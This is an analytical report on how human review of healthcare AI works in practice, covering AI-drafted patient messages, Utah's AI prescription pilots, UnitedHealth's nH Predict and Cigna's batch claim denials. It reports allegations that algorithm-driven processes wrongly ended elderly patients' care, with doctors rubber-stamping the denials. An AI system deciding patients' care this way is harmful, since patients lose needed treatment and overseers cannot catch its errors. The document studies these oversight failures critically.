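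The tools used to audit a model for bias also need checking. Rickman tried three programs that rate how positive a text is, and one scored records differently when only the gender changed. He dropped it because it would have made a fair model look biased or hidden a real bias.

Changing words in a written record can't show whether a scribe misunderstands some accents more than others, so an auditor would also need recordings of different people reading the same script. Paired tests also leave out the human review. To find out what differences between groups remain after that review, a hospital or council could compare a sample of signed notes with their recordings and measure, for each group of patients, how many of the health problems discussed reached the final note. This would require permission to keep the recordings.

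Individual social workers can't assess these tools for accuracy and bias alone. Parker reports that local authorities have no detailed information on how different tools compare on either, and that pressure on resources pushes them towards quick, light-touch pilots. Rickman suggests that regulators who care about fairness should require developers or deployers to measure it.

### California's exemption for reviewed messages

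California's AB 3030, which took effect on 1 January 2025 (BCLP), applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to produce messages containing a patient's clinical information. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for contacting a human. Neither is required if a licensed or certified human provider has "read and reviewed" the message (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024).

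There is a reasonable case for this exception, because it gives clinics a reason to have someone read each message and because patients might soon ignore a disclaimer that appeared on every one. A doctor who has checked and adopted a draft can also fairly call it her own. If reviewers caught nearly every error, patients would lose little by not seeing a disclaimer.

Biro's results suggest that reviewers miss most errors, since doctors in the simulation caught no error more than 35% of the time. If 20 of every 1,000 drafts contained a dangerous error and doctors caught 35% of them, 13 would still reach patients. The real number could be higher or lower. None of these messages would need a disclaimer if the doctors had read and reviewed them, because the exception depends on whether a review took place, not on whether it worked.

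The exception is also hard to enforce. A doctor who sends a draft unread doesn't qualify, but the patient can't tell her message from one she read carefully. Metnick, a healthcare lawyer, advises providers to make sure that review doesn't become a rubber stamp, and notes concerns that the exception could give patients a false sense of security.

The law treats review as a substitute for disclosure, but the two protect patients in different ways. Review helps only if the doctor notices the error, while disclosure gives the patient a reason to question the answer, and the contact instructions show her where to go. Both might help a parent who has just read that her child has a stomach bug when the child actually has ketoacidosis. None of these studies tested whether a disclaimer makes patients more careful, so its safety benefit is uncertain. But nearly all the older adults in the University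 of Michigan's poll wanted to be told, and a clinic can tell them at almost no cost.

California could require the disclaimer on reviewed messages too, perhaps with a line saying that a clinician had checked the draft. Or it could limit the exception to clinics that put test messages with known errors in their doctors' queues, stop them before they reach a patient, and publish how many the doctors catch.

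## AI prescribing in Utah as human review is reduced in stages

California's exemption depends on a professional reading each message before the patient sees it. Utah is testing what happens when physicians gradually stop reviewing every prescription in advance. An AI system renews prescriptions or, in the newest pilot, writes new ones. Physicians first approve every case, then check cases only after the pharmacy has received the prescription, and finally review only a small sample.

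### The agreement with Doctronic

Utah normally requires a licensed professional to authorise a prescription. In 2024 its legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can set such rules aside for one company and one product. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this requires a "regulatory mitigation agreement" that the agency regulating the field must also sign. An agreement initially lasts up to 12 months, and the office can end it at any time. The agreement gives the company relief from state enforcement but does not protect it from lawsuits.

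Doctronic, which offers an AI health assistant and video visits with doctors, signed the first such agreement on prescriptions in October 2025. The state made it public the following January, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). It hopes that faster renewals will mean fewer missed doses and hospital visits. The contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out how a renewal works:

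1. The patient proves her identity through an outside service and photographs her pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software compares the label with her dispensing record from Surescripts, a US prescription network.
3. It asks her to confirm the medicine and dose, what she takes it for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines and supplements, allergies, current symptoms, and recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
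4. It applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician.

The system has to escalate if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the patient's information conflicts, or her answers suggest the drug may be harming her. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician. The AI can't start a drug or change a dose, and after a limited number of renewals the patient has to see a clinician.

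The agreement originally covered about 190 drugs, including antidepressants, birth control pills and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances and, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The list includes the diabetes drug metformin, which seems to conflict with the last exclusion because the memorandum gives metformin as an example of a drug for which recent kidney tests matter.

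### The three phases

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has sent it |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

These are the terms of the signed agreement, and the state's letter to the medical licensing board describes Phase 2 the same way. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes Phase 2 as a check of 10% of cases, in which physicians would leave about 900 of every 1,000 renewals unread.

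The office has since made it harder to leave Phase 1. Each group of medicines now moves to Phase 2 separately, after pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. The agreement lists benchmarks for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no figure that Doctronic must reach.

Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in Phase 1, according to Fierce Healthcare. The results so far therefore come from a human-in-the-loop system and do not show how the AI performs when it sends renewals on its own. Doctronic's initial term ran to October 2026, and continuing beyond that required a new decision by the office.

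### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed 91% of the time. If she wanted more information instead, a second physician looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. Physicians considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious. Applied to 1,000 requests, these percentages give:

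| AI's decision | Physicians' judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician approved | 655 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Renew | Neither approved | 22 |
| Escalate | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Escalation was overly cautious | 87 |

The 22 renewals that neither physician approved matter most for the later phases, when the AI would send such renewals to the pharmacy itself. They may not all have been harmful. A physician may have wanted a blood pressure reading that would have turned out normal. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as posing no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk.

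The 97% figure is favorable to the AI because only the renewals that the first physician held up got a second opinion. A second physician might also have held up some that the first approved. If second physicians had approved 91% of all the recommended renewals, as the first ones did, both physicians would have approved only 85% (91 + 91 − 97).

The sample was also small. If the results covered 250 requests, for example, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, and the 95% confidence interval around the 91% would run from roughly 86% to 94%. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so they may have an interest in the result. The office has begun an independent review.

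Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it escalated too cautiously. This could spare patients needless delays. But the change might also lead the system to approve more renewals that it should have escalated, and the Phase 1 results would apply to an older, more cautious version. Each escalation takes up a physician's time, presumably at the company's expense, so the company has some incentive to escalate less, although the office says its agreements give companies nothing to gain from doing so. Repeating part of Phase 1 after any major change would show whether the new version is still safe.

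### Why agreement doesn't prove that a renewal was right

The physician and the AI can agree because both lack the same fact. Reviewers judged the renewals on the information that the AI had gathered, and a dispensing record shows which drugs a patient received but not how she is doing. In its *Policy Memorandum*, the office lists what a full health record might add:

- recent laboratory results and blood pressure readings
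- a new diagnosis, such as kidney disease or bipolar disorder
- a recent pregnancy
- a note that another doctor has stopped the drug or changed its dose

Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that Doctronic's system can't measure a patient's blood pressure, whereas a pharmacist can. Suppose a patient takes lisinopril for high blood pressure, and her blood pressure has recently become too low. She feels well and answers every question honestly. The AI recommends renewing the prescription, the physician sees nothing wrong, and the case counts as agreement between them.

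The office considered allowing renewals only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepted a free video appointment. It recommended a weaker rule, under which Doctronic must offer both and record why a patient declines. It thought the stricter rule would add little safety because the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which a full record matters most. That is doubtful while the list includes metformin, which requires kidney tests. The office also argued that many ordinary refills are based on similarly limited information, that the pilot would produce valuable data, and that the stricter rule would make access harder for some patients. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and some of them have no record to retrieve. This is a reasonable argument against turning those patients away, but it doesn't explain why a patient who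 has a record, and whose drug requires kidney tests, should be able to decline.

Agreement may also reflect automation bias, since a reviewer who approves everything would produce an agreement rate of 100%. As with drafted messages, planted test cases, such as a request from a patient who takes a blood thinner and mentions black stools, would show how carefully physicians read. Following up a sample of patients would show how often renewals that both the AI and the physician approved turned out badly.

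### What 250 cases can show

Suppose that physicians review *n* renewals and find no serious errors. If the AI makes serious errors at a true rate *p*, and each case is independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 250 cases, it gives an upper limit of 3/250, or 1.2%. At that rate, the system would make 120 serious errors a year if it later handled 10,000 renewals a year. The true rate could be far lower, but 250 cases without a serious error aren't enough to show that. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 such cases.

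The limit of 1.2% also assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 2.4%.

Counting each group of medicines separately is an improvement. Under the original rule, nearly all of the first 250 patients could have been renewing allergy tablets and cholesterol drugs, and the AI would have started sending out blood thinners with hardly any evidence on them. But the groups could still hide differences between drugs. If they follow the classes in the formulary, aspirin is in the same group as the prescription blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and the whole group might enter Phase 2 after only a few dozen renewals of the riskier drugs.

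About three months into the pilot, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. This is limited evidence that the AI would be safe with less human review, because a physician had authorised every renewal, so any dangerous ones the AI recommended may never have reached a patient. The most relevant evidence for Phase 2 is which renewals physicians stopped and how much harm each would have done.

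### What a 10% sample would miss

In Phase 3, a physician who reads a random tenth of the renewals will on average see a tenth of the serious errors. If there are *k* errors in a month, the chance that the sample contains at least one is about 1 − 0.9ᵏ. The agreement also allows a 5% sample, for which the chance is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. For an invented month with 1,000 renewals:

| Serious errors in the month | Chance that a 10% sample contains at least one | Chance with a 5% sample |
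|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% |

With two errors a month, it would take 11 months to have a 90% chance of sampling at least one. By then there would have been 22 errors, about 20 of them unreviewed. These figures also assume that the physician recognises an error when she sees it.

A random sample is much better at revealing a general decline than at finding rare mistakes or problems with a drug that few people take. If an update caused physicians to disagree with a quarter of renewals, a sample of 100 would show it within a month. But if only ten of the month's renewals were for a particular drug, the physician would typically read one of them.

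The office could improve the odds of catching a harmful renewal at no extra cost by having physicians read a larger share of renewals for risky drugs and a smaller share for the rest. Timing also matters, because a physician who reads the file two weeks into a 90-day supply can still prevent most of the harm, but a patient with a 30-day supply may have finished it before the monthly review.

In addition to the sampling in Phase 3, the AI still escalates difficult cases, and patients and pharmacists can raise concerns. Doctronic must also report any complaints and harm it learns of. But the AI won't escalate a case it misclassifies as simple, and a patient may not connect a fall with a prescription renewed two months earlier.

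### The dispute with the licensing board

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) demanded the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members. The signatories objected that the state had told them about the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that each refill calls for a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

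The state refused a day later in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It considered the pilot to be operating safely at the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal. It added that several medical professionals had vetted the plan, that the board's role was advisory, and that the board should have made its recommendation in a public meeting.

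This answered the demand for immediate suspension well, but not the board's underlying objection. The board's reasoning applies mainly to Phases 2 and 3, in which no physician reassesses the patient before the drug goes out. The state also invited the board to examine how often the AI and physicians agreed, but the agreement rate can't reveal mistakes that both make.

In its May memorandum, the office replied more fully that the board has too favourable a view of how ordinary refills are handled. Doctors covering for colleagues often approve refills from a queue without looking closely at recent tests. In Utah, a pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's authorisation. This seems right, so the fair comparison is with a hurried doctor rather than a thorough one. But the office acknowledges that there is little national data on how carefully doctors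 review refills. It also acknowledges that a pharmacist meets the patient face to face, and that past records matter most in chronic illness, which is what Doctronic handles.

The office also weighs the risks against the harm from patients not taking their medicines, which it links to about 125,000 US deaths a year. That number is a poor guide to what the pilot could achieve. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, a share that includes patients who can't afford the drug. After three months, the office had no robust evidence of benefits, though many would probably appear only in Phase 2, when patients no longer have to wait for a physician.

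The board didn't get the suspension it wanted, but the office made the pilot more cautious. The office removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a headache drug. For three blood thinners, including apixaban, it proposed that the AI ask about bleeding before each refill and escalate if the patient reports any, and that these patients see a physician after about 90 days. The board and the office now have a joint working group. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board to express concern about the pilot and urge the board to press for strong safeguards.

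*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes an agreement under which the state won't enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the contract. Every renewal carries a physician's name, which gives the patient and the pharmacist someone to contact. The name doesn't mean that a person made the decision, because in Phase 3 the physician may never have seen the case. The agreement also protects the physician from state discipline if all she did was serve as the named prescriber and rely on the AI.

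Doctronic's terms of service added to the problem by stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". In May the office proposed deleting that clause, and it now reports that its contracts prohibit companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

In October 2026 the state announced three more pilots. August AI will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults, much as Doctronic does. The other two go further, because the AI will assess patients no clinician has yet seen for the problem.

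Nolla Health's app treats mild to moderate acne. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), it scores the acne using photographs of the face from five angles, picks a medicine from a restricted list and can issue a first prescription. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the list contains only eight creams and other topical medicines. For the first 100 patients, physicians review every prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, they review the prescriptions weekly, after the AI has issued them. From then on, they check at least 10% a month.

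Unlike Doctronic, Nolla has published targets to meet. Before review can be reduced, physicians must agree with at least 95% of the AI's prescriptions, and the AI must not have missed any "hard stop", a condition that rules out AI treatment, such as pregnancy, severe acne or being under 18. In the first stage, two physicians independently review each case. If a severe adverse event occurs, physicians go back to reviewing every prescription.

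These are better rules than Doctronic's, but the first 100 patients are too few to show reliably whether a system meets the 95% target. A system with a true agreement rate of 93% would still reach 95% in about three of every ten samples of that size. Whether a system passes also depends on how the office counts agreement when there are two physicians. Doctronic's results would fail a 95% target on the first physician's judgement (91%) but pass it if either physician's approval were enough (97%).

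There is even less evidence on hard stops, because only patients who have one can test whether the AI notices it. If ten of the first 100 patients had a hard stop and the AI caught all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% (using the exact formula, because there are too few cases for the rule of three). Nolla could fill this gap by testing the AI on several hundred invented patients who each have a hard stop. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company tested more than 10,000 cases before launch (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). In its internal tests, the AI agreed with doctors more than 96% of the time, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. The AI could reach that rate and still miss a large share of hard stops if few of the test patients had one.

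Acne is nevertheless a sensible place to reduce review early. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, which patients can see, and the app checks in with them every week. A mistake with a blood thinner such as apixaban can kill someone before anyone notices. The office says it requires more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. On that principle, 250 cases without problems should count for much less with apixaban than with an acne cream.

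The companies already hope to cover more patients and drugs. Fadul would like to treat patients from the age of 13, and Nolla is exploring birth control. Pavelle hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs to Doctronic's list once the system has proved safe. Each step would need the state's approval, and the board now has more influence than it did over Doctronic. Nolla met with the board before the launch, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. But good results with acne creams would be weak evidence that the system can safely prescribe contraceptive pills, some of which can cause blood clots.

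Expect Fitness's pilot covers pelvic-floor therapy for women with urinary incontinence, pelvic pain or problems after childbirth. The AI assigns diagnosis codes from a questionnaire and drafts a home exercise plan, which a licensed physical therapist reviews in the initial phase. The company needs written approval to reduce this review. A patient can stop an unsuitable exercise as soon as it hurts, so the more serious risk is probably that her pain has a cause that exercise won't treat. A therapist who sees only the questionnaire and the plan could easily miss this too, and would then record agreement with the AI.

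## An American insurer's predictions of how long older patients need care

In Utah's pilots, the AI can renew a prescription but must pass doubtful cases to a physician. UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, describes a similar rule, under which its staff can extend cover for an older patient's stay in a nursing facility but only a physician can end the cover. That physician works for the company that pays for the stay, though, and a patient wrongly refused cover may go home before they can get out of bed alone.

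The patients are enrolled in Medicare Advantage. Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. In Medicare Advantage, a private insurer provides the benefits, and more than half of those eligible choose it. The government pays the insurer a set amount per member, so the insurer keeps more money when members use less care.

Post-acute care is the nursing and therapy that people need after a hospital stay, such as help learning to walk again after a broken hip. Its high cost makes it an obvious place to look for savings. In 2023, traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 per stay in a skilled nursing facility, $24,000 in an inpatient rehabilitation facility and $43,000 in a long-term care hospital, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. In 2026, 95% of Medicare Advantage members have a plan that requires the insurer's approval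 for a skilled nursing stay.

### From prediction to denial

nH Predict is a tool from naviHealth, a company that began managing post-acute care for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019 and that UnitedHealth bought in 2020. It compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of about six million earlier patients. It then estimates how long she will stay, how much function she will regain and what help she will need afterwards.

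UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) sets out the company's account of how a case proceeds:

1. Before admission, a care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, approves the stay or refers the request to a medical director, who is a physician. Coordinators stopped using nH Predict at this step in May 2023.
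2. Once the patient is in the facility, the coordinator uses the prediction to plan her discharge and to help choose dates for reviewing whether she still needs to be there.
3. At each review, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either extends cover or refers the case to a medical director.
4. The medical director decides whether she still needs daily skilled care that, in practice, only such a facility can provide. If not, cover ends.
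5. The facility gives her a notice. She gets a detailed explanation only if she appeals.

An independent body called a Quality Improvement Organization hears the appeal. If she loses, she can ask it to reconsider, then go to an administrative law judge and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council. In the meantime, she must either leave or stay and risk paying the bill herself.

On this account, a human makes every denial, and the medical director never relies on the prediction. This gives humans more authority than assessors have in Australia's home care system, where they can't overrule the algorithm. But a prediction can affect who loses cover even if the physician never sees it, because it influences when coordinators review patients. If each review had a 3% chance of wrongly ending a patient's cover (an invented figure), a patient reviewed four times would have an 11% chance of wrongly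 losing it, and one reviewed eight times would have a 22% chance.

The coordinator also decides which cases the physician sees. NaviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors, so most of the people who could notice that a prediction doesn't fit a patient are coordinators. A coordinator who thinks an 85-year-old needs another week can approve it if she feels free to depart from the prediction. Whether coordinators feel free to do so is one of the main disputes in the lawsuit over the tool.

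### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. His estate and another family sued in November 2023, and others have since joined. The plaintiffs want to represent everyone whom UnitedHealth denied benefits because of nH Predict.

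In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors and knew that it had a 90% error rate. They also allege that:

- patients who appeal get more than 90% of denials reversed
- naviHealth set targets to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and disciplined or dismissed staff who departed from the predictions
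- staff refused to show patients their nH Predict reports, calling them proprietary
- when a patient won an appeal, naviHealth immediately asked for new records so that it could start the process again

The plaintiffs make the 90% reversal claim "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but don't claim direct knowledge of it. The 1% target comes from an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, and HEALTH CARE un-covered traces it to naviHealth's internal documents for 2023. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of members appeal, but their source covers a different market, plans bought under the Affordable Care Act. In Medicare Advantage, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of denied requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*.

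If the 1% target existed, it presumably applied to the average stay across many patients, since 1% of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. An average leaves some room for individual needs, but a coordinator who gave one patient ten extra days would have to take those days from her other patients' stays, whether or not they were ready to leave. The target would therefore influence her decisions even if no rule required her to follow any particular prediction.

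UnitedHealth denies the allegations. A naviHealth spokesperson said in the 2023 CBS News article *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan. UnitedHealth Group specifically denies the paragraph about the 1% target in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*, filed in September 2026.

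The company's central claim and the plaintiffs' could both be partly true. Physicians might have read the file before signing every denial, while coordinators under pressure to meet a target sent them too many borderline cases. The court may have to decide whether denials made this way count as decisions by physicians.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs continue with the claim that UnitedHealth broke its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, how the company evaluates coordinators, and what its internal AI Review Board did (*Order*, 2026). The company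 does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data.

In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for plans that didn't deliver the promised review. On 1 September Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins let UnitedHealth add a defence to this claim, the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that companies have filed with a regulator. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) had given the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for class status and set a trial-ready date of December 2027. In *Minute Entry*, Elkins (2026) records that the parties were told at the September hearing to propose extensions.

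As of late 2026, nobody has proved the allegations, and the court has not certified a class. Even if the plaintiffs win, the case might reveal little about how accurate nH Predict is, because the surviving claims are about who made the decisions.

### Why a 90% reversal rate isn't a 90% error rate

The best recent figures on appeals come from HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), in which the US health department's inspector general examined requests to 19 insurers in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities. The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of these denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials that came back to them. For every 10,000 requests, that gives:

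| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Denied | 1,200 |
| Denied, appealed and reversed | about 205 |
| Denied, appealed and upheld | about 11 |
| Denied and never appealed | 984 |

Insurers could have wrongly denied anywhere from 17% to 99% of the 1,200 and still had a 95% reversal rate. The figure is 17% (205 denials) if every denial that nobody appealed was correct, and 99% if all of them were wrong.

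The true share is probably below 95%, because patients with a strong case have more reason to appeal. But many people don't appeal because they are ill or confused, or have no relative to do the paperwork, and their cases may be just as strong. People who already live in nursing homes are likely to be among the least able to contest a decision, and the inspector general found that insurers denied 40% of their requests, compared with 11% for everyone else.

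A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first decision was unreasonable. An insurer may reverse a denial because the hospital sent in missing records or, as KFF notes, to avoid an outside review and a lower quality rating. Reversal rates vary widely between services. According to the American Hospital Association, insurers in the inspector general's companion report on 2024 reversed 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals.

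To find the error rate, a reviewer has to examine a random sample of all denials, including those that nobody appealed. The inspector general did this for one week of June 2019 and found that 13% of the sampled prior authorisation denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample is old and covered all kinds of care, so it is weak evidence about nursing stays today. Still, 13% amounts to a large number of wrongful denials, though it is far below the share of appealed denials that insurers reverse.

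In June 2024 naviHealth denied 14% of the admission requests it handled, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. These figures don't measure nH Predict, because they are for admissions, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators had stopped using the tool for those a year earlier. If that is true, the 97% reflects poorly on naviHealth's human reviewers. HEALTH CARE un-covered, however, presents the figures as evidence about decisions tied to an algorithm, and LeadingAge, an association of aged care providers, treats the reversals as mistakes by algorithms or AI.

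Testing the tool itself would require comparing each prediction with how long the patient needed care, which is hard to know once the prediction has influenced when she left. NaviHealth could hide the predictions from a random half of its coordinators. The predictions would seem to be preventing unnecessary days if those coordinators' patients stayed longer but recovered no better, and to be sending people home too early if those patients returned to hospital less often.

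### The Senate investigation

In October 2024 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, then under Democratic control, published *Refusal of Recovery*, which gives denial rates from the insurers' own records. It reports that UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of prior authorisation requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. In 2022 UnitedHealthcare and CVS denied these requests about three times as often as requests in general, and Humana denied them more than 16 times as often. According to Axios (2024), the subcommittee found that UnitedHealthcare's rate rose as the company introduced automated processes.

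The timing is suspicious, but it can't separate the effect of the prediction from other changes. UnitedHealth brought in an entire company, with its own staff and review procedures. Insurers also relaxed many approval rules early in the pandemic, so 2020 may be an unusually low starting point. The rates combine several types of facility, and the evidence before the court in Minnesota shows that UnitedHealth doesn't use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term care hospitals. Yet HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports that UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS had some of the highest denial rates for those services.

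An insurer that wants to spend less can therefore deny a lot of care without a prediction. nH Predict may still be part of the problem, but this suggests that removing the tool would leave much of it in place, because the reviewers would still work for a company that saves money when they deny care.

### Denials in bulk

Cigna's PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis") system raises the simpler question of whether the human reviews anything at all. The software checks whether the test or treatment on a claim matches a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will pay. Claims that don't match go into a batch for a company doctor to deny.

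The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit against Cigna allege a speed of about one claim a second. Rejecting 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each would take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours if they spent even five minutes on each.

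Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so the doctor's signature added nothing to the software's result. The doctor never looked at the case, which goes beyond automation bias and makes the reviewer's catch rate in the error formula zero.

Cigna has replied that PxDx is simple sorting software rather than AI, that it covers mostly inexpensive tests and procedures, and that it applies after treatment, so nobody goes without care. These are fair points about the harm, since a patient with an unexpected bill for a vitamin D test is much better off than one who has to leave a nursing facility. There is even a case for automating such decisions openly, because opening each file may achieve little if Cigna's doctors have agreed that a test is never justified for a certain diagnosis. But Cigna would then have to tell patients that a rule had rejected their claim, and make it easy for a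 doctor to explain why a particular patient was an exception. A signature from someone who hasn't read the file suggests that the patient's case has already been considered individually.

The case against Cigna is also at an early stage. The court's *Minute Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 15 October to ask for class status and Cigna until 23 December to oppose it.

### What the law asks of the reviewer

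Lawmakers have responded mainly by requiring a human to make the denial, and by specifying what that person must consider. The main rules differ in whom they cover and what they demand:

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it demands | What could show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare's coverage rule, in force since January 2024 | Medicare Advantage insurers | Decisions rest on the individual patient's circumstances, and a physician or other professional with suitable expertise reviews a denial on medical grounds | A recent assessment of the patient, and reasons that refer to it |
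| California's SB 1120, since January 2025 | Insurers and health plans under state regulation | Only a licensed physician or other competent professional can deny care as medically unnecessary, and a tool can't rely solely on data about groups | State inspection of the tool, and a record of who decided and what they read |
| Arizona's HB 2175, since July 2026 | Insurers under state regulation | A medical director reviews each such denial individually, using independent judgement and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation | Logs of when the director opened each file, and how often she rejected a proposed denial |

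Medicare's rule is the most relevant to the dispute over nH Predict. In guidance from February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare told insurers they can use software to predict a length of stay but can't end care based on the prediction alone. They have to reassess the patient before they issue a notice ending care. Lokken lost his coverage in 2022, too early for this rule to help him.

The state laws wouldn't have helped him either, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth for the same reason. California's and Arizona's laws therefore mainly protect people with other kinds of insurance, although the patients in the best-known case about AI denials are on Medicare.

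Signing denials in bulk would clearly break Arizona's law. It is much harder to show that a medical director who spent ten minutes on a file used independent judgement. She can open every document, write a paragraph about the patient and still assume from the start that the referral is right. The word "solely" in the state laws also gives insurers a lot of latitude, because one glance at the notes arguably means the insurer relied on something besides the software.

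Patients cannot check any of this. A Medicare Advantage patient gets the detailed explanation only after appealing, so most people who lose coverage never receive it. Sending it to everyone with the original notice would take insurers some work, but patients could then see whether the reasons fit their case before deciding whether to appeal.

Regulators can check more if they collect the right records. The inspector general recommended that Medicare regularly collect data on each request, including the type of service and any contractor that handled it. The agency neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations about nursing facilities. Data on each request would reveal a contractor with unusually high denial rates, but not whether its physicians were making their own judgments. An auditor could test that, as with drafted messages, by planting files of invented patients who clearly qualify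 for care and counting how many the medical directors deny.

### Medicare's own pilot

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior approval, but in January 2026 the government began testing it in six states, as KFF reports. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Spending Reduction model, or WISeR, uses AI and other technology to review requests for a limited set of services. These services include skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for arthritis, all of which Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud. The trial excludes nursing facility stays and emergency care.

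Private technology companies run the reviews. Their software can help approve a request, but only a licensed clinician can decide that a request fails Medicare's criteria. A provider can correct a rejected request and resubmit it as often as necessary.

The companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves, adjusted for the quality of their work. The clinician who checks the AI therefore works for a company that earns more when requests are denied. This brings into traditional Medicare the incentive that makes people distrust Medicare Advantage insurers. There is still a reasonable argument for trying it, because some of these treatments are expensive and do little for many of the people who receive them, and a correct refusal can spare a patient a useless operation.

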